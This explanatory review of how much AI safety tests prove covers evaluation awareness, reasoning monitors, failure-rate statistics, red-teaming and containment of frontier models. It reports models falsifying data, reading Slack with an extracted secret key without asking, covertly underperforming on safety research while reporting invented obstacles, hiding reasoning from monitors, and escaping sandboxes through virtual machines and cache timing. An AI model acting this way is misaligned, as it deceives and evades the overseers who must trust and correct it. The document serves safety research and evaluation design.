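If the model never recognises the test, the chance of 20 clean runs is 0.08%, so a clean result would be strong evidence against this kind of model. If it recognises half the runs, the chance is about 4%, and if it recognises 95% of them, the chance is 74%. Extra runs can make up for occasional recognition if it varies randomly between runs. But if something in the scenario always reveals the test, testers learn nothing about unobserved behaviour even from a thousand runs.

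In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also tested whether awareness changed a model's behaviour by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, as Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes. Covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

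This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers directly changed awareness of being tested. The test was still useful despite that awareness, since o3 acted covertly in more than a tenth of runs when its reasoning mentioned a test. However, the failure rate measured under these conditions was an underestimate.

In some tests, models have since written about being tested in a larger share of runs. OpenAI reports two sets of results. Apollo tested Astra for three days before the model's release, and OpenAI measured whether new models recognised a test when it replayed tasks from Codex, its coding agent.

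| Model and setting | Runs with written signs of awareness |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in replayed Codex tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra in replayed Codex tasks | 9.6% |
| Various models in the original Codex tasks | 0.76% |

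Models wrote about being tested much more often in Apollo's scenarios, which were designed to tempt them into deception, than in replayed office work. Even in real work, they occasionally suspected a test. Figures from different tests are therefore hard to compare. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) say that any claim about evaluation awareness must state its conditions, denominators and scoring procedures.

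In Apollo's simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra may be far more honest, or it may be better at recognising this kind of test. Because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and the testing period was short, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

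OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness but performed similarly on most alignment evaluations, according to the company's system card. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes this to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but the model might also show more signs of awareness because it writes down more of its suspicions, which would make it easier to study than a model that kept them out of its reasoning.

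### Sandbagging

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters most in capability evaluations, because a model that hid its skill at hacking or biology could stay below a threshold and avoid the safeguards that a true score would trigger. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model could evade even monitors built to detect sandbagging. This shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it would do so without being told to.

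Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's researchers on similar behaviour they later noticed, which nobody had asked for. On safety and alignment work, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, framed as either safety research or work on improving capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing.

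Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats these tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by 50%, which fits this explanation. Whatever the cause, researchers who trusted Astra's reports would have wasted time on problems that weren't there.

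The UK AI Security Institute had found no sabotage when it tested Astra as an assistant on AI safety research. It was looking for sabotage in individual runs, where a modest loss of effort may look like an honest mistake. OpenAI found the difference by comparing matched tasks, so it didn't need a judge to guess what the model intended. The same method could help detect sandbagging in capability tests, but only if testers can think of a framing that makes the model try harder. The Institute has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in a game designed for the purpose.

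### More realistic tests

If models behave differently in tests, an obvious response is to make the tests look more like real work, but this is difficult, partly because a capable agent can investigate its surroundings. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the Institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the Institute's research.

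Testers could remove the clues by using real websites and software, but then any misbehaviour would affect real people. Simulations avoid this but contain small errors, such as those that Astra noticed.

OpenAI instead builds tests from past work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model produce the next one. Another AI model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, or 0.063% of tasks, and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking anyone, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

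To check how realistic these replays were, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated, and asked it to pick the original. It mistook Astra's simulated version for the original 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra did write about being tested far more often than models had in the original tasks. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes the comparison with Sol fairly convincing for this kind of work, unless Astra often recognised the replays without writing it down.

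Replays can't show what a model will do in situations that no earlier model has faced. OpenAI's replays also can't show how a model behaves over days of its own work, because OpenAI generated only the last turn of each conversation. The most worrying behaviour of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview appeared only after a 24-hour alignment review, when staff were already using the model under monitoring, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. It argues that control should rely mainly on gradual deployment and live monitoring, with testing before deployment as a necessary supplement.

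### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act, and testers can search it for signs of test awareness or bad intentions. In the Institute's supply chain test, the chain of thought showed that Astra had considered the scope of the exercise in every one of a subset of runs likely to lead to an attack. This ruled out one innocent explanation, that Astra had overlooked the scope.

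This method works only if the chain of thought reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI tested how well its models could control their reasoning by giving them problems along with odd instructions about how to think, such as alternating capital and small letters. For chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

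A model with this much control could leave out whatever would alarm a monitor. Astra sometimes wrote much less after OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in some successful simulated attacks, Astra used its tools without writing any reasoning. In most of the sessions where Astra underperformed on safety research, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do so.

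OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, which is reassuring because the model may still have to write down the thinking that complicated sabotage requires. Monitors that also see the model's actions do much better than those that see only its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage company systems secretly, and a monitor with access to everything caught nearly all of the successful attempts. But that monitor was tuned to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, and a company that monitors millions of sessions can't investigate every alarm. Actions alone are a poor guide to sandbagging, because deliberate failure can look the same as an honest mistake.

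### Looking inside the model

Testers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, they run pairs of prompts through the model, one resembling a test and the other resembling real use. They look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two, then check whether it appears in new runs. This can reveal awareness that the model never writes down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unwritten signs of awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written ones. Using another method, which translates activations into text, Anthropic found signs of awareness in 16% of cases where the model had written nothing about it.

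The researchers can then suppress the pattern and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some forms of misaligned behaviour increased. The result agrees with the experiment on o3, in which researchers edited the written reasoning instead. Suppression is more useful when a model's written reasoning doesn't mention that it suspects a test, because there is then no text to edit.

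Apollo argues that outside evaluators should have access to a model's activations and to any tool the developer uses to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. Apollo also has an interest in this, but its reasoning is sound. If a developer finds that its model behaves worse with that awareness suppressed, an outsider without the same tool will get too favourable a result.

These methods are much less mature than ordinary tests. A probe may respond to features that often accompany tests, such as tidy formatting or an artificial-sounding request, and suppressing a pattern may disturb other behaviour. Misbehaviour could then increase because of the disturbance, not because the model believes the situation is real. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated patterns of similar strength and seeing whether behaviour gets worse in the same way. Ulurmak and Kurban want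 researchers to validate these internal indicators before using them to measure safety. That is hard when the model doesn't write down that it recognises a test, because researchers can't use its own account to determine whether the probe was right.

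## What a clean test result proves

In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the automatic reviewer, and the system card gives the rate as 0.0%. When testers look for a failure and don't find it, they have a null result. But Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that "zero is not a rate". A model that fails once in 5,000 tries will usually pass a test of 500. Even if the model never recognises the test, the strength of a null result depends on how many trials the testers ran, how they chose the inputs and what they want to conclude.

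### The rule of three

Surgeons had the same problem. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, wrote to colleagues who were reporting series of operations with no complications at all. If a complication has probability *p* in each operation, and the operations are independent, the chance that *n* of them all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce a clean series 5% of the time is the solution of

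(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, and it works well when *n* is above 30. Drug regulators require the same calculation when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial, according to the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

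Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent trials and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as 0.0003. If customers then use the model 100 million times in similar ways, it could fail anywhere from zero to about 30,000 times. To bring the upper limit down to 100 failures, the developer would need three million clean trials.

Many published tests are far smaller. Reichherzer and his co-authors mention an experiment in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini, trained not to scheme, never showed a particular kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, it could still misbehave in that way as often as about once in 930 runs. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) used only three answers to each prompt and found no failure in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. The rule of three doesn't work for so few trials, but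 by the exact formula, three clean answers are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to five small models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27.1%. The extra sampling also changed the ranking. Llama at first responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

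The strength of a clean result depends on the judge as well as the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever they report none. If a judge notices only 80% of failures, 10,000 clean trials provide about as much evidence as 8,000 with a perfect judge, and the upper limit in the example rises from 30,000 failures to 37,500. The result also depends on what counts as a failure, as it does with attack success rates. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), a Gemma model produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in 14.1% of its answers.

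### When an attacker chooses the input

The rule of three applies to future inputs only if they resemble the test inputs. An attacker breaks this condition by looking for the input that works best.

Suppose one prompt in a million always makes a model give instructions for a weapon. A test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of missing every such prompt, and the developer would then correctly calculate that the average failure rate is below 0.03%. Ordinary users would trigger the failure about 100 times in 100 million uses. But an attacker who finds one of these prompts can succeed with it every time and post it online for others.

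An attacker may not need an exotic prompt. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request, not meant to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For deliberate misuse, it is therefore better to measure how much effort an attacker needs to find a prompt that works than to average over prompts. FAR.AI does this by estimating the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak.

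### How far a clean benchmark should change a belief

A developer usually wants to know whether a model is acceptably safe, and an upper limit on the failure rate doesn't answer this directly. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a clean result favours the conclusion that the model is acceptably safe over the conclusion that it isn't.

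Let *p*<sub>u</sub> be the rate of harmful answers if the model is unsafe, and *p*<sub>s</sub> the rate if it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on *n* prompts is the chance that the unsafe model would pass, divided by the chance that the acceptable one would:

Λ = ((1 − *p*<sub>u</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>s</sub>))<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the ratio Λ is 1, a clean result is no evidence either way. The smaller Λ is, the more a clean result favours safety. The odds that the model is unsafe after a clean result are the odds before the test multiplied by Λ.

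AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The table shows how much evidence of safety a clean result on a benchmark of this size provides. In this example, an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one, and before the test, the tester thinks the model is equally likely to be either.

| Harm rate: unsafe / acceptable | Λ for 520 clean prompts | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed for Λ = 0.1 |
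|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 458 |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% / 0.0005% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

The same clean result is therefore strong evidence about a common harm but very weak evidence about a rare one. An unsafe model with a harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts, and the acceptable model has a 77% chance, so both usually pass. The evidence would still be weak if Kaur had compared the unsafe model with one that never failed, instead of one with a similar harm rate, because the ratio of their chances of passing would be 0.59.

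A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, even a perfect result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

The stakes help determine how small the ratio must be. If *L* is how many times worse releasing an unsafe model is than a needless delay, and *O* is the odds before testing that the model is unsafe, a developer should release only if Λ is at most 1 ÷ (*L* × *O*). A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, needs a ratio of at most 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

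Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the underlying result dates from 1983. The lack of peer review matters little because readers can check the formula themselves. The harm rates are assumptions, though, and a developer can make a small benchmark look sufficient by choosing a conveniently high rate.

### One failure against a clean sheet

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful answer. At the lower rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.54, which is stronger evidence than a clean result. At 1% and 0.5%, Kaur finds that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer.

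At the rates in this last comparison, an unsafe model would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one between two and three times. A single failure would therefore also be evidence that the model is acceptable, lowering the chance that it is unsafe from 50% to about 13%. Kaur's comparison doesn't mean that a clean benchmark can cancel out a discovered danger.

A single safety failure is much stronger evidence on the separate question of whether the model can do something at all. If a model writes a working attack on a browser and the testers can reproduce it, the danger exists, even if many other attempts didn't work. If the testers would wrongly report such a success 1% of the time when a model lacks the ability, the finding multiplies the odds that the model has it by up to 100. A clean result barely changes those odds, because a model that rarely uses the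 ability would probably have passed too.

This asymmetry is the best general argument for red-teaming. A red team can prove that a danger exists without a representative sample, and the developer can start a repair after one success. But one success doesn't show how often the danger will arise or how much damage it would do. It also doesn't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones if every model has some jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute had found one in every model it had tried to break.

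### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

Attack success rates are hard to compare between companies. Kaur points out that even if they were comparable, an attack that works on most unsafe models would still be a poor test if it also "works" on safe ones.

Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that a red-teaming campaign finds harm in an unsafe model, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it reports harm in an acceptable one, perhaps because a lenient judge mistakes vague text for dangerous instructions. If a campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is

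Λ = (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>).

In Kaur's illustrative figures, one campaign reports harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a clean result is 0.11 times as likely from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. A second campaign also reports harm in 90% of unsafe models, but in 85% of acceptable ones. Its ratio is 0.67, and five clean repetitions provide slightly less evidence than one clean result from the first campaign. If both rates were 90%, a clean result would provide no evidence either way.

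To learn *q*<sub>1</sub>, a developer can run the campaign on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their red teams catch them. A positive control can mislead if the model under test recognises the evaluation and the control doesn't. Learning *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder because the developer needs a model already known to be acceptable.

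The developer also has to count trials correctly. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh search.

### Trials that aren't independent or representative

The formulas for benchmarks assume that each prompt is a separate draw. In practice, researchers often write many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

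effective number of prompts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same family. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of just 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274. In the table's top row, this weakens the likelihood ratio from 0.07 to roughly 0.25. Kaur warns that the correction is only an approximation.

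Test results are also harder to interpret when a model answers each prompt several times. Anthropic reported in its 2023 documentation for Claude 2 that the model had given a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. The company had collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted the prompts that produced such a response rather than the responses themselves. Readers can calculate a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer, but not how often a user would receive one, which is closer to what they need to know.

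The test inputs may also differ from real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions that people had put to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. This is limited as a criticism of the benchmarks, because both are meant to resemble attacks, not ordinary conversation. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

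Even an enormous benchmark can't establish an upper limit on a model's failure rate in use unless there is some known link between the test requests and the ones users send. The model might fail only on a kind of request that the test leaves out, and that kind might be most of what users send.

### Measuring rare failures without millions of trials

Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can sometimes measure rare failures much more cheaply. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old method for estimating the frequency of rare events. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers common, collect some, and give each a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

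estimated failure rate = (1 ÷ *k*) × sum of the weights of the harmful answers,

where *k* is the number of answers sampled. If a certain harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Reichherzer and his co-authors developed a related method, ALE, for models that a developer has trained to avoid a particular fault. Their main example is a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained to compare secret passwords in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. Two thousand runs typically produce no failures before or after the training, so direct counting can't show whether the training helped. ALE measures how the training changed the probability of each next word, then pushes the probabilities in the opposite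 direction until the fault becomes common. It counts the failures at that point and extrapolates back to estimate the trained model's failure rate.

Across 41 cases, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the rate the researchers measured directly. With about 1,000 labelled runs and a cheap preliminary scan, the method could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The researchers needed the model's full word probabilities from before and after training, which a developer has but an ordinary outside tester does not.

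Kaur's limit applies to passive trials, so these methods partly avoid it. Kaur says the most important open question is whether a more active search could find rare harms with fewer trials. However, ALE measures a fault the developer has already described, on prompts the developer has already chosen. Angell and colleagues go slightly further, using their results to forecast the average and worst risk on similar, untested prompts. Neither method finds a harm that nobody thought to define, and both studies used models much smaller than a frontier model.

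### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) examines safety claims that don't concern failure rates, such as "this model has no hidden objectives". A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested produces the same clean record as a model with no hidden objective. The ratio in Kaur's formula is then exactly 1, however many trials the testers run.

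Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other documents on AI. For each, they compared the level of model access that the required evidence seemed to assume with the level independent testers could routinely get, and called the difference the audit gap. They found a gap in all seven cases they examined most closely, and rated California's frontier AI law as relying on access that independent testers don't have at scale.

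These ratings involve a lot of judgement. The researchers checked only four of the 21 documents against the original legal text, and used agreements from 2024 and 2025 to judge what access testers had. The paper's point about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the ratings, but it is narrower than the title suggests. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability or to establish an upper limit on its rate of biased answers.

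A developer may not need to prove that a model has no hidden objective. If monitoring and restricted access would stop the model from acting on one, the developer can argue that a particular use is safe even if the model is misaligned. Seth and Sankarapu respond that such controls limit the risk only while they work, and that laws often require evidence about the model itself. They are right, but a law could require evidence about the controls instead.

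They also reject a comparison with aircraft and medical devices, which regulators approve without proof that nothing can go wrong. Engineers know a great deal about how those products fail. Physics or chemistry also limits the conditions those products operate in, while frontier models have no comparable limits.

To narrow the gap, Seth and Sankarapu want outside testers to examine models internally as well. The developer would supply a probe for the property being tested, show that disabling certain components changes the behaviour, and compare the model before and after safety training. A tester would then reproduce the results on secure hardware. They concede that the strongest objection is that a probe may work reliably without detecting the property that matters, and so add only an appearance of rigour. They would abandon much of their position if evaluators began routinely catching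 hidden objectives by testing behaviour alone.

### Red-teaming as theatre

Other critics doubt that red-teaming is meant to prove anything. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues studied six red-teaming exercises, on models including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They concluded that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk would "verge on security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them.

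All six red-teaming exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. The exercises often had vague aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and crowdworkers with little time kept returning to whatever kind of harm was easiest to produce. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harm found, and it was often unclear whether anyone had fixed the problems.

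Feffer and colleagues report that in all six cases, red-teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which partly answers the charge of theatre. They also acknowledge that they could see only what companies had disclosed. A company that releases a model after red-teaming may have fixed the faults first, so the release doesn't prove that the testing was theatre. The charge also fits some later work poorly, such as the fixes OpenAI made after testing by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

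Microsoft staff responded to such doubts in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which calls for imitating real attacks on whole products instead of testing only the models. Their experience is useful to other red teams, but the number of products they attacked isn't evidence that those products became safer.

Kaur's formula gives a more exact way to judge whether an exercise is theatre. An exercise provides no evidence of safety if an unsafe model would pass it as easily as a safe one. Even if an unsafe model would be less likely to pass, the exercise may be worthless in practice if no result would change what the company does. Feffer and colleagues therefore want red teams to state beforehand which danger they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable, and to say afterwards who is responsible for fixing the problems they find.

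### Combining evidence in a safety case

A developer rarely has to rely on one test. In a safety case, the developer starts with a specific claim, for example that releasing a model won't help novices make biological weapons. It then divides this into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. One might be that filters block dangerous requests, and another that staff will notice and ban persistent attackers.

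The strength of a safety argument built from several claims depends on how those claims combine. If the argument depends on all four of its claims being true, and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the argument has only about an 81% chance of holding. If the four claims instead describe independent barriers, each enough to stop an attacker, the chance that all four fail is about 1 in 160,000.

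Several tests of the same claim can also reinforce one another. If the tests are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing each of three tests, while a safe model always passes. Each clean result has a ratio of 0.1, and three clean results together have a ratio of 0.001.

Now suppose that 5% of unsafe models recognise all three tests and behave well throughout. The chance that an unsafe model passes everything is

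0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.051.

The combined evidence is about 50 times weaker than the simple multiplication suggested. A fourth test of the same kind would lower the figure only to 0.050. Adding a probe of the model's activations that catches 80% of unsafe models, including those that recognise tests, would lower it to about 0.01. A different kind of evidence can therefore help far more than another test with the same weakness, even if the new method is less accurate.

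For a similar reason, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend combining fixed benchmarks, adaptive attacks, attacks the developer hasn't seen, and checks on harmless requests. Seth and Sankarapu ask for three kinds of internal evidence for the same reason. But their three methods all examine one model and may rest on the same mistaken idea of what deception looks like inside it.

It is hard to measure how much such weaknesses overlap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes a way to calculate confidence in a whole argument from belief, disbelief and uncertainty about each part. The calculations assume that the evidence is independent, but the paper acknowledges that it often isn't, such as when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) identifies the same problem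 with doubts about an argument, since one doubt may be more likely to be justified if another is.

Kaur suggests calculating the most confidence that each piece of evidence could add, and rejecting any safety case that claims more than the total. But Kaur has developed the method only for null results, and isn't confident that it would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with expert judgement. Until someone finds a better method, a developer can at least list what its tests have in common. If the same AI model judged the benchmark, the red-teaming and the alignment evaluation, one blind spot in that judge could have produced all three clean results.

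## Tests as conditions for continuing training, internal use and release

A safety case changes what a company does only if work stops when the argument fails. By late 2026, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its rules for training, and it reviewed each model before staff or the public could use it. In its 18 November account, OpenAI says that it evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage, and that a model needs a safety review before the next stage. The company considers whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and access.

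Most of the evidence on these procedures comes from the companies themselves, so it is better evidence of what they require on paper than of how often their reviewers reject a model. Outsiders have checked a few parts. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risk, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, as Singh reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, whose first assessments are "complementing our safety cases", according to a company statement quoted by Zvi. But Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that these assessors have "very narrow scopes to their access".

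### Containment during research

OpenAI trains, tests and experiments with its models in sandboxes. It doesn't yet trust a model to behave well, so it relies mainly on limiting what the model can reach. Each sandbox gives the model few privileges and runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. Network barriers cut the cluster of computers off from the internet.

To test the containment, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, break out of their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. Some of them escaped from the virtual machines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Others communicated by changing what was stored in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load. OpenAI says it fixed flaws in several virtual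 machines and added checks for models that try to collaborate. A successful escape shows engineers what to repair, while a failed attempt is weaker evidence because the next model may be better at escaping.

During training and again before deployment, OpenAI also tests monitorability, its term for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. A fall in monitorability matters even if the model's behaviour hasn't become worse, because monitoring is one of the main protections at this stage.

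*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that has connected the safety case to the computers that run the models since November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. When a researcher starts the job, its software requests an identification number from Control Room. The job submits that number each time it needs output from a model, and the software running the model checks that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room cancels the permission, and the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request.

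OpenAI put the control where the models run because thousands of changing research programs would be a poor place for a critical safety measure. However, the 35 seconds begin only after a person or system has decided to stop the job. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising, and its teams then had another 30 minutes to determine whether the alert was false before they were expected to pause the activity. A model could therefore keep acting for about an hour without anyone missing a target, and Control Room's 35-second delay would be only about 1% of that time.

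### Internal use and public release

A sandbox offers much less protection once OpenAI's staff connect a model to the internet, Slack and the company's code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding software and live monitoring. The company monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, watching especially for models that get around security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorized places.

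Developers therefore need better evidence of alignment before staff use a model than before a sandboxed experiment. Collecting that evidence in advance is hard, as OpenAI learned in July when a model built for long tasks failed during staff use in ways that its tests had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new evaluations that the model had to pass, and improved the model's alignment on long tasks, before restoring limited access. It also added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control.

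Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before public release. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, checks the safety evidence and recommends safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The November account describes the group's role more loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group.

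OpenAI evaluates a model's behaviour at all three stages, but the right response to a bad result depends on the stage. An escape attempt during research may be tolerable if the sandbox holds and engineers learn from the attempt. If the same model had access to the company's Slack, the attempt would be a reason to withdraw the model.

### Safety cases for training runs

Safety cases usually concern whether a system is safe to deploy "in a given context", as Feakins, Habli and Morgan put it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). This kind of argument doesn't suit a training run well, because the finished model doesn't exist when the run begins and nobody knows exactly what it will be able to do. The developer can still argue that the training tasks won't reward bad behaviour, that the sandbox will contain the model, and that monitoring will reveal if either assumption is wrong.

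OpenAI built its guidelines of 29 September 2026 around these three arguments, which it calls alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use of a model by staff or customers. This is a reasonable place to start, since models can learn to cheat for a high score during reinforcement learning.

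The guidelines recommend that developers use both AI agents and people to look for training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment. Developers should also measure how often a model recognises a test, and set a level above which the work can't proceed. This limit could tempt a developer to reduce the number of recorded cases by training the model not to write about its suspicions. The guidelines partly guard against this by keeping the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automated graders that decide its rewards, so the graders can't reward the model for making its reasoning look innocent.

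To test containment, OpenAI recommends having checkpoints from frontier training runs attack the sandbox, subject to a safety analysis. An older model may be too weak to find the holes that the new one will find. But the test lets a possibly dangerous checkpoint try to escape, which is safe only if the outer barriers hold. OpenAI also wants developers to store agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them, which would help investigators establish what happened in an incident.

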